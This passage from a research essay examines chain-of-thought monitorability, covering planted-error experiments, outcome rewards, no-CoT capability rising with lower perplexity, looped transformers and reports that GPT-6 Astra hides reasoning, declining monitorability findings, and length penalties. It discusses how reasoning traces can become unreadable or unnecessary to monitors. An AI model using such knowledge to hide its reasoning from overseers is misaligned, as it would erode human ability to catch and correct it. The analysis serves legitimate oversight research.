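The measurement somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the columns. Xiong and colleagues took the best score in the first 300 steps as the early gain and measured late gains against that peak. Because the scores are noisy, picking the best of several overstates the early gain and understates the late one. They also drew only four responses per hinted problem, compared with 30 in OpenAI's tests, so the sampling problem that Guan and colleagues found could well be worse here.

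Even so, the kind of training data mattered. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code. Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. When the smaller model trained for 600 steps on everything else and then 600 steps on instruction following, its average score peaked at 0.566, compared with 0.420 without instruction following. Monitorability did not reliably improve with task performance, and on some tests the two moved in opposite directions.

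Xiong and colleagues also tried to explain the gains in monitorability. Monitorability tended to be higher when a model's word choices were more predictable, which suggests that training had narrowed its reasoning to fewer, more regular patterns. They also measured how strongly the model attended to each part of the preceding text when it produced the answer. Checkpoints with higher monitorability attended more to the prompt and, if anything, less to the trace. The researchers concluded that the gains came mainly from these changes and not from stronger causal reliance on the trace.

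Their intervention gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. They altered the conclusion at the end of a reasoning draft and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability tended to do better on this test on most tasks. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model. Attention averaged over a whole network is poor evidence of causation, so the results from the altered drafts should count for more. But a model can pass this test by copying the last conclusion it reads, without using the reasoning that led up to it.

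### Similar curves, different measures

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found an early rise followed by a long flat stretch, and Xiong and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of their evaluations. Comparing the start of training with step 300 would suggest that outcome rewards help, while comparing step 300 with step 800 would often suggest that they have no effect or do slight harm.

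The levels differ mainly because the tests differ. Anthropic counted how often a model mentioned a hint on questions it could answer without a trace. OpenAI included tasks that require substantial reasoning, and tested whether a monitor could predict behaviour from anything in the trace. OpenAI's models also had very low monitorability on Scruples, a test closer to Anthropic's that measures whether a model bends its moral judgements to please the user.

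Chance may account for part of the variation. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) used GRPO with an outcome reward to repeatedly retrain small models that already admitted when their solutions had failed. The share of failures they admitted varied far more between retrainings than the share of problems they solved. When a reward does not depend on a behaviour, training can increase or decrease that behaviour by chance, so a trend from one or two runs may not recur.

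### Does the answer come to depend more on the trace?

Neither a count of mentions nor a monitor's score can settle this. Yu and colleagues came closer by scoring their puzzle-solving model's traces on 40 tasks before and after training. Their measure of causal importance is the average difference between the probability of the final answer after each token of the trace and its probability after the whole trace. It is near zero if the answer was already as likely at the start as at the end.

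Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency, scored with an outside model, fell on 17. Outcome rewards therefore had no uniform effect on either measure. Tasks whose traces mattered more at the start tended to have traces that mattered more at the end (a rank correlation of 0.40).

The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On advanced geometry, for example, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations and the point where two lines met, and its answers came to depend more on the trace. On a task that required changing a grid of numbers step by step, accuracy improved while the trace shrank to a vague plan. In the simplified model, training seems to have raised *m*, the success rate through the trace, on the geometry task and *d*, the success rate of the direct route, on the grid task.

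That interpretation needs some caution. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated only weakly with gains in causal importance (0.17), and that correlation could easily be due to chance. The correlation with gains in sufficiency was much clearer (0.57). Causal importance is also measured through a series of forced answers, so strictly speaking, the decline on those 19 tasks means that the model needed the trace less.

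Training on hard problems doesn't always increase monitorability either. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics problems it rarely solved, its average monitorability reached only 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems and 0.36 for a mixture. Its accuracy was also lower. The researchers suspect that the model got too few correct answers to learn much from the reward. Training on a hard task can reinforce use of the trace only if the trace leads to a right answer often enough to earn a reward. Doubling the response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy rose slightly.

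The pattern also appears in models that take images as well as text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often lowered the faithfulness of these models' reasoning, as judged by another model, even on questions without a misleading caption.

Where a task does force a model to use its trace, the trace may become harder to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examined the seemingly nonsensical wording in some reasoning traces. In its experiments, this wording arose when training covered kinds of reasoning that the original model could not produce. A model should also gain most from writing out its work on these tasks. The paper proves that outcome rewards place no limit on such drift, and that limiting it also limits the expected reward. Training could therefore make answers depend more on the trace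 while making the trace less informative to a human reader.

OpenAI has since become less optimistic than its two frontier runs suggested, and it expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning can increase how well models can control what they write in their traces, and that better pretraining improves what they can do without writing a trace. OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are proxies, and a model that can control its trace or do without it may still use it.

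## Planted errors and the effect of task difficulty

Outcome rewards do little to encourage a model to use its trace when it can answer equally well without one. On a hard enough task, however, answering directly fails. In the simplified model from the loan experiment, *d* then falls far below *m*, and rewarding right answers is enough to encourage use of the trace. If this reply is correct, developers who want a model to use its trace may only need to train it on problems it can't solve any other way.

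### Why an answer might need written steps

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute without writing out intermediate steps. Theorists make this limit precise by comparing the transformer to a circuit whose depth stays the same however large the problem becomes. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a manageable number of components. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain-of-thought inside TC⁰, and that writing intermediate steps takes them beyond it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. A transformer of fixed depth probably can't do this directly for networks of every size, but it could write down the points it has reached and extend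 that list step by step.

The number of written steps matters too. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) surveys these results and notes that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit of size T by writing T steps.

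These theorems only partly support the reply. They depend on widely held but unproven assumptions about which classes of problem are different. They also concern problems that grow without limit, so a network with dozens of layers might still handle every case in a benchmark. The steps also don't have to be readable, since any tokens that record the state of the computation would work.

Experiments show the expected pattern. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped only on benchmarks whose problems theorists believe are inherently serial. It also cites a 2021 result in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K after fine-tuning with written steps, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning without them.

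A model may also need written steps because of gaps in what it has learned. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, consider the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model that first writes down "Paris" can combine two associations it has met often, instead of relying on one it has rarely met. If A is the country, B its capital and C the climate, and A tells us nothing more about C once we know B, then

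P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) × P(B|A)

Prystawski and colleagues proved that reasoning through intermediate variables helps in a simple case, a chain of variables in which the learner only ever sees neighbouring pairs. A penalty also pulls the learner's estimates towards uniform guessing, so its direct estimate for two variables it has never seen together is a uniform guess. Its estimate through the intermediate variables is a mixture of the truth, with weight λ between 0 and 1, and the uniform guess. The error of this estimate is 1 − λ times that of the direct estimate.

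They also trained small transformers on data from artificial networks of 100 variables. Each sample contained a cluster of neighbouring variables, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models predicted these pairs better when they first generated the variables in between, but generating irrelevant variables did not help. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, the intermediate steps made no substantial difference. The models could directly predict related pairs almost perfectly if those pairs had appeared together in local training data.

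That last result poses a problem for the necessity reply. If a model needs a step only because two facts never appeared together in its training data, further training can remove the need. A long reinforcement learning run on similar questions might do this by repeatedly pairing questions with their answers, which would raise *d*.

Longer chains don't always make written steps more useful, either. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, analysed an idealised learner that infers a procedure from worked examples in its prompt. If all T steps follow the same rule, each example shows the rule T times, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If every step follows a different rule, this advantage can vanish, but written steps can still help when the steps are noisy. Suppose there are two possible states, and each step leads to the right one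 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, a margin of 60 percentage points. After two steps the margin falls to 36 points (68% against 32%), so the right final answer is harder to identify than the right next step.

### Corrupting one step

These explanations suggest why a model might need its trace, but they don't show that any particular model follows the steps it has written. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by planting errors. They mainly tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, on GSM8K, the exam questions of MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then put an error in one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace, deleted everything after it, and made the model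 continue.

In one of their examples, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." In the altered step, she buys 7 apples, for a total of 12. The model can ignore the error and write that she has 8 apples. It can correct the error, for instance by noting that the problem gives 3 apples, not 7. Or it can follow the error, continue with 12, and get the answer wrong.

On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or swapped an operation. On the other benchmarks, they planted verbal errors, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right, a misleading analogy, or a reversed conclusion. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of cases in which each model followed the error, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets.

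| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek distillation | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed more errors on tasks where they were less accurate. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where every question has four options and Jia and Mu used the same kinds of error throughout. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, which was easy for it, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

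### Difficulty or the kind of error?

The comparison across benchmarks has an obvious flaw. GSM8K was both the easiest benchmark and the only one with numerical errors, so Gemma might have resisted those errors because they were numerical. Jia and Mu therefore planted verbal errors in GSM8K, and numerical errors in a BBH task that consists of multistep arithmetic. Gemma followed the errors this often:

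| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma followed numerical errors about sixteen times as often on the harder task. This somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the easier task's 3.9% includes swapped operations, which Gemma seldom followed. When Jia and Mu altered numbers by the same rule on both tasks, the rate was 8.6% on the easier task and 64.5% on the harder one, about seven and a half times as high. The size of the error made little difference; adding 1 to a number misled Gemma about as often as doubling it.

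A regression on all 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. Those shares depend on the mix of cases in the sample, and they understate the importance of the kind of error. On multistep arithmetic, numerical errors misled Gemma more than three times as often as verbal ones. On four mathematical and logical subjects in MMLU, verbal errors misled it more often. Gemma followed between 7.4% and 18.6% of the numerical errors in those subjects, and about half of the verbal errors in two of them, abstract algebra and college mathematics.

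Llama is an even clearer exception. When Jia and Mu planted confident verbal errors in its GSM8K traces, it wrote nothing after the error in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the false claim as a final answer. This result, which they left out of their main figures, suggests that a model can follow a false sentence even on fairly easy problems if the sentence looks like a conclusion.

### Does a wrong answer mean the model followed the error?

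Jia and Mu counted an error as followed whenever the final answer was wrong. Two people labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations and always agreed on which had gone wrong, but they found that the scoring program had misread some correct answers on BBH. In a random subset, they put the share of followed errors on BBH at 24%, where the program had put it at 44%. The order of the benchmarks didn't change, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, but this subset contained only 60 continuations. The misread answers were words or letters, so the misreadings shouldn't have affected multistep arithmetic.

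A model working near the limit of its ability might also go wrong after any disturbance, even if it didn't rely on the planted step. Jia and Mu checked for this and found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted wording than continuations that ignored the error, but on BBH the difference was small (1.7% of the distinctive tokens against 0.8%).

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, give another reason for caution. They made seven kinds of change to the traces of nine reasoning models, and the change that most consistently reduced accuracy was a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The rewriting removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked less. A wrong answer after an edit therefore needn't come from a false step.

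Conversely, a right answer doesn't always mean that the model didn't use the planted error. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the model has to evaluate "not(True) and False", and the planted step is that "not(True)" is true. The whole expression is false either way, so a model that used the planted step would still answer correctly. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, avoided this problem by manually checking that each planted error would change the answer if the model used it in the rest of its reasoning.

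### Recovery can be a sign of careful reading

The low rates on easy tasks may mean that the trace is decorative, as Jia and Mu believe, or that the model repaired the error, which was also possible in earlier tests with planted mistakes. Jia and Mu used a model to judge whether each recovery ignored or corrected the error, but its judgments depend too heavily on its instructions to settle this. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of recoveries classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Much of the disagreement concerns continuations that use the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Human labellers usually classed these as ignoring the error, and they agreed most with the version that gave 89.2%.

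A person can't tell from the text alone whether a model that recovered silently had detected the error. Yee and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding either 1 or 101 to a number in traces from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. If the altered number had no effect on a model, it should recover equally often from both errors, but all three recovered more often from the larger one. GPT-4 mentioned more of the large errors and silently recovered from fewer, while the other two models' additional recoveries were mainly silent. Some of those silent recoveries must therefore have depended on the error. GPT-4 also recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the error appeared twice.

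Von Recum and colleagues took problems that all nine of their models could solve, edited the models' own traces, and sampled eight continuations from each edited trace. The models often recovered by writing more. In most conditions, a majority of the continuations were correct for nearly every problem. The models were more likely to express doubt after an edit, often beginning with "Wait", but the effect faded within about five sentences. The DeepSeek distillation that Jia and Mu also used wrote traces about 9% longer after a false step and 15% longer after an invented mathematical fact. These extra checks suggest that the models were not ignoring their traces.

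Other evidence is less favourable to reasoning models. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked to, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. Short irrelevant thoughts distracted larger models more easily than smaller ones. A model's resistance to planted text therefore depends on the kind of text as well as the model's ability.

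A model's competence can even reverse what a test score appears to mean. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a score based on how much the probability of the answer changes when one step is missing. Among traces that reached the right answer, the score averaged 0.230 for those that people had judged faithful and 0.405 for those judged to be after-the-fact justifications. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that truly solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a justification may be tied more tightly to its answer. The human labels are judgements about text, so they don't prove which traces the model used. But the result gives reason not to assume that a model ignored its trace just because editing the trace had little effect on the answer.

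Recovery from one false step also doesn't show whether the model needs the rest of its reasoning. Jia and Mu left the question and all the earlier steps in place, and let the model write new steps before answering. In the apples example, the model can recompute 8 from the question and use it in every later step. It has then ignored the false step, but its answer still depends on the steps it writes afterward.

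### The reasoning-trained model

The DeepSeek distillation followed far fewer errors than Gemma or Llama, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on every benchmark. It also followed fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K, although its accuracy was only 14 points higher on MMLU and it already followed few errors on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute its resistance to a habit of checking that comes from reinforcement learning. This fits von Recum and colleagues' findings, though the distilled model would have acquired the habit by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces.

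The set-up may explain some of the difference. Reasoning models usually think at length in a marked section and then write a shorter explanation. Jia and Mu planted their errors in the explanation, so the model could read the right answer in its earlier thinking if that was still in its context. They also kept only explanations with at least four steps, which left 1,603 continuations and probably changed the mix of easy and hard MMLU questions. They always took the model's most likely next token, and the model solved only 38.5% of GSM8K, compared with about 85% on public benchmarks. This row of the table is therefore weak evidence about how reasoning training changes the effect of difficulty.

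### Difficulty, competence and the direct route

Jia and Mu measured difficulty by how often a model got the right answer with its trace. This is *m* in the simplified model, but the necessity reply is about *d*, the success rate without a trace. A task can have a low *m* because the model fails with or without a trace, and the reward then does little to encourage using the trace.

For each benchmark, Lanham and colleagues report *d* and a score for how often planted mistakes changed the answer. The score was highest on AQuA (0.52), where *d* was lowest. It was lowest (0.07) on the easier set of science questions, where the model got 96% right without writing a trace. In general, the lower *d* was, the more the model relied on its trace.

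The gain from writing a trace, *m* − *d*, predicted the score much less well. Besides LogiQA, another exception was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The trace lowered accuracy there by almost five points, yet the score was the third highest, at 0.23. The model seems to have relied on its trace when it was unsure of the answer, whether or not this helped. An outcome reward would encourage such reliance only where it led to more right answers.

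Difficulty also depends on the model. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks and followed more errors on each. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) planted arithmetic errors in partial GSM8K solutions and had 13 models complete them. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, while larger models lost much less. To separate the effect of the model from that of the trace, Von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's edited reasoning. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, recovered on about 97% of problems when it continued a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning, compared with about 67% when the small model continued QwQ-32B's.

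Jia and Mu's models had at most 9 billion parameters, and a frontier model may not need a trace for a task that requires one at that size. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing one sentence from the traces of general-purpose frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, changed less than 18% of their answers on GSM8K and simple sentiment judgements. This is a mild test, because a capable model can often reconstruct the missing sentence from the others.

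## How much frontier models can do without written reasoning

A problem that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may be easy for its successor to answer directly. Suppose a model solves 98% of a set of problems with its trace and 60% without it, while its successor solves 98% with a trace and 97% without one. The incentive to use the trace, *m* − *d*, falls from 0.38 to 0.01, even though training still rewards right answers in the same way. On problems that the older model could not solve at all, the successor's *m* may have risen at least as much as its *d*, in which case the incentive has not fallen.

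A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve without writing any reasoning. In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI found that this capability improves as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some architecture changes also improve it.

### From better prediction to better direct answers

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The base model is the network after pretraining on a very large body of text, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For a text of N tokens,

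log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

and perplexity is the exponential of this. If the model gives a probability of 1/4 to every token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

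Lower perplexity should bring better direct answers, because a direct answer is a prediction of the next few tokens. Ordinary text often gives a result without the working, as when a report lists three costs and then their total. A base model that has never seen those figures can reliably predict the total only by adding the costs inside the network, so pretraining strengthens whatever lets it do that. *Quiet-STaR* described the limiting case, a perfect predictor that gains nothing from written rationales.

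*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that base models with lower perplexity strongly tend to become fine-tuned models with greater capability without chain-of-thought (no-CoT). The post urges developers to publish their models' no-CoT "time horizons" alongside their perplexities, as OpenAI has done. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%.

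Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary of the post written by a language model, gives the estimate for an internal OpenAI model as 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, and says the trend would reach an hour by 2027. The summary is a poor source for exact figures. Minutes also measure only loosely how much reasoning a task requires, because a person might spend most of the 25 minutes looking up facts that a model can recall at once.

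### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

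GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but hardly differs from it on this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In the simplified model, *m* rose a great deal in those years while *d* rose much less, if perplexity is a good guide to it. The incentive to use a trace would therefore have grown on many tasks. Since early 2026, *d* has probably been rising quickly as well, which narrows the gap between *m* and *d* on any task where *m* is already close to 1.

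Mowshowitz notes that the held-out dataset behind the perplexity figures is small and that a change of tokenizer, which alters how text divides into tokens, may have affected the comparison. Newer models also train more heavily on code, so a test on code might make them look better than they are. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that perplexities on code, web text and miscellaneous material correlated strongly across open-weight models, which somewhat eases the concern about code.

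A correlation also doesn't show how much of the gain in *d* comes from pretraining. Newer models tend to have both lower perplexity and better fine-tuning, and either could improve their direct answers. Ivanov separated the two for overall capability, using 19 open-weight reasoning models and a score that combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, newer models still improved by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly improvement of the best open-weight models. Repeating the analysis with no-CoT scores would show whether *d* also rises at a fixed perplexity.

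### Looped transformers and the reports about Astra

A standard transformer passes information through each of its layers once before it produces a token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, repeats the same layers several times first. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a 2025 Google result in which a model with k layers, looped L times, came close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. Six layers looped four times would thus perform roughly as well as 24 layers on those tasks, without four times as many parameters. Looping lets the model take more consecutive steps without writing anything down between them.

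Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used this design, and that the design could hide some or all of its reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers said Astra reasoned less in visible text. Pachocki replied that the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

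Astra's looping and its shorter reasoning traces may not be connected. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation with a summary, Raschka thinks a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol for similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. According to the summary, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra that the model's traces have become less monitorable, but nothing ties this to looping.

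Raschka's explanation is plausible for the length of the traces, but Astra might still answer unusually well without a reasoning trace. Barlark reports that draganover's post refitted the trend between perplexity and no-CoT performance without Astra, and that Astra then scored about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. OpenAI had included Astra in its fit, which made the model look closer to the trend. If the figure is right, something other than lower perplexity improved Astra's direct answers. Looping is an obvious candidate, though comparing whole commercial models can't isolate its effect.

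### Models that reason when told not to

Estimates of *d* can also go wrong because models often write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models on the same questions in three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, the "requested" answer, it asked for the final answer without any working. In the third, the "forced" answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, or a few words.

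In one example, a model was told to divide 10 by 2/3 and give only the final answer. It instead wrote 84 tokens, starting with an explanation that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When forced to answer, it gave the unevaluated product 10 × 3/2, which the scoring counted as wrong.

The main panel had 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. When asked to answer directly, they wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Rates for individual models on GSM8K ranged from 0% to 100%. A judge model found at least one step of reasoning in 63% of the answers over 16 tokens on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the shorter answers on any benchmark. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", about a third of the answers exceeded 16 tokens.

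The most accurate of the 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode switched off. These were its gains from step-by-step reasoning, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.0 | 16.2 |

The first column probably understates how much Qwen4-Max needed written reasoning for competition mathematics, because the model gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions even when the prompt asked for the answer alone. If those answers already had the full benefit of reasoning and the other 21% had none, the remaining gain would be 21% of 16.0 points, or about 3.4, which is close to the observed 2.7.

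In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. Such comparisons can overestimate *d* and therefore underestimate the value of a trace. In the panel, forcing direct answers instead of requesting them changed which model gained more from reasoning in about one in five pairs.

Forced answers can also underestimate what a model can do without written reasoning, as the unfinished product suggests. The loan model had the same difficulty with a format it had never practised. Showing models five solved questions with bare answers first raised their forced accuracy on GSM8K by 2.9 points. The true *d* is therefore probably somewhat above the forced score. For a model that reasons when told not to, it may be well below the score the model gets when asked to answer without reasoning.

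Outsiders now find it hard to measure *d* in frontier models. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. According to Barlark, draganover's post excluded any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of samples, and counted any remaining samples that contained reasoning as wrong. This would keep written reasoning from inflating the scores, but would lower them slightly.

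### Being able to skip the trace, and skipping it

There is a strong case that newer models can do more without a trace. OpenAI's measurements and the correlation with perplexity both support it, and better prediction ought to have this effect. But a no-CoT score, like any forced answer, can't establish that models also stop using the trace where it still helps. A direct test would take problems on which successive models still do better with a trace, plant errors in the traces, and count how often the errors change each model's answer.

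A model that ignores a helpful trace earns less reward, which counts against the further claim, but this incentive weakens as *m* − *d* approaches zero.

Ariel and colleagues' results also suggest that models, at least the open-weight ones, keep using written reasoning where it helps. Although asked to show no working, the models gave more long answers on harder questions. On both mathematics benchmarks, the odds of a long answer rose by about 11% for every 10-point increase in a question's difficulty. On MATH-500, these long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for full step-by-step reasoning. The long answers therefore achieved about 70% of the accuracy gain that full reasoning gave over forced answers.

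On three benchmarks, models that answered better without a trace also tended to gain more from one. Across the panel on MATH-500, each extra point of forced accuracy went with about 1.07 extra points of gain, so accuracy with a trace rose roughly twice as fast as accuracy without one. The slope was also positive on GSM8K (0.34) and BIG-Bench Hard (0.82). This complicates Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models can rely less on their traces. When a benchmark is hard for a group of models, the more capable ones may gain more from reasoning because they reason better. The gain has to shrink once accuracy with a trace approaches 100%. Compared with requested answers on MATH-500, a trace added an average of 56 points for the third of the panel that gained most, but 2.7 points for Qwen4-Max.

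The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a broader decline in monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make an agent monitorable. Many of these properties were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Monitors typically review an agent's actions as well as its reasoning, as AISI notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitorability could fall even if every answer still depended on the model's written reasoning, for instance because that reasoning had become harder to read. AISI's findings are a reason for concern about oversight, but they don't establish that models have stopped using their reasoning.

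Without written reasoning, a model can't do tasks that need more consecutive steps than its network can perform before it must answer. A deeper network can perform more steps, but if Pachocki's figure is right, Astra has at most about twice GPT-4's depth per token, while writing a thousand tokens of reasoning lets a model run its whole network a thousand more times. The limit also affects tasks that aren't very long. The forced answers of Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in Ariel and colleagues' study, suggest that it still needed written reasoning for about one in six of the MATH-500 problems.

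## Penalties on the length of the reasoning

Under an outcome reward, a model that writes a trace and ignores it earns the same reward as one that gives the same answer immediately. A length penalty favors the second model by lowering the reward as the trace grows longer. Developers use such penalties mainly to save computing time. Another hope is that training will remove text that doesn't help the model answer, since every token lowers the reward. A reader could then assume that the model uses whatever is left.

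### The effect of a cost per token

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed cost, c, for every token. With a trace of L tokens, a model that ignores its trace now earns *d* − cL on average, and one that uses it earns *m* − cL. Answering at once still earns *d*. Suppose that c is 0.0002 and the trace has 500 tokens, so that it costs 0.10 in all, and that *m* is 0.98:

| Success rate without the trace (*d*) | Answer at once | Write a trace and ignore it | Write a trace and use it |
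|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

A model that writes a trace and ignores it always earns 0.10 less than one that answers at once, so the penalty discourages text the model doesn't use. But it also discourages useful text whenever *m* − *d* is smaller than the penalty. When *d* is 0.90, using the trace adds 0.08 and the penalty subtracts 0.10, so the model earns more by leaving the trace out.

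The model could also shorten the trace. If it could do the same work in 300 tokens, the penalty would be 0.06 and the reward for using the trace would be 0.92, compared with 0.90 for not using it. The reward is the same whether the model cuts those 200 tokens by dropping pointless remarks or by packing its steps into denser text.

As models improve, a fixed length penalty becomes more likely to make them drop the reasoning trace. If a new base model raises *d* on some task from 0.40 to 0.90, a penalty that used to be too small to have this effect will now push the model to drop the trace.

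### What penalties cut in practice

Developers often use more elaborate methods than a flat penalty. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three. ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed length before grading it, so there is no incentive to shorten a response that already fits. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. The group length penalty (GLP) rewards right answers for being shorter than the model's other responses to the same question.

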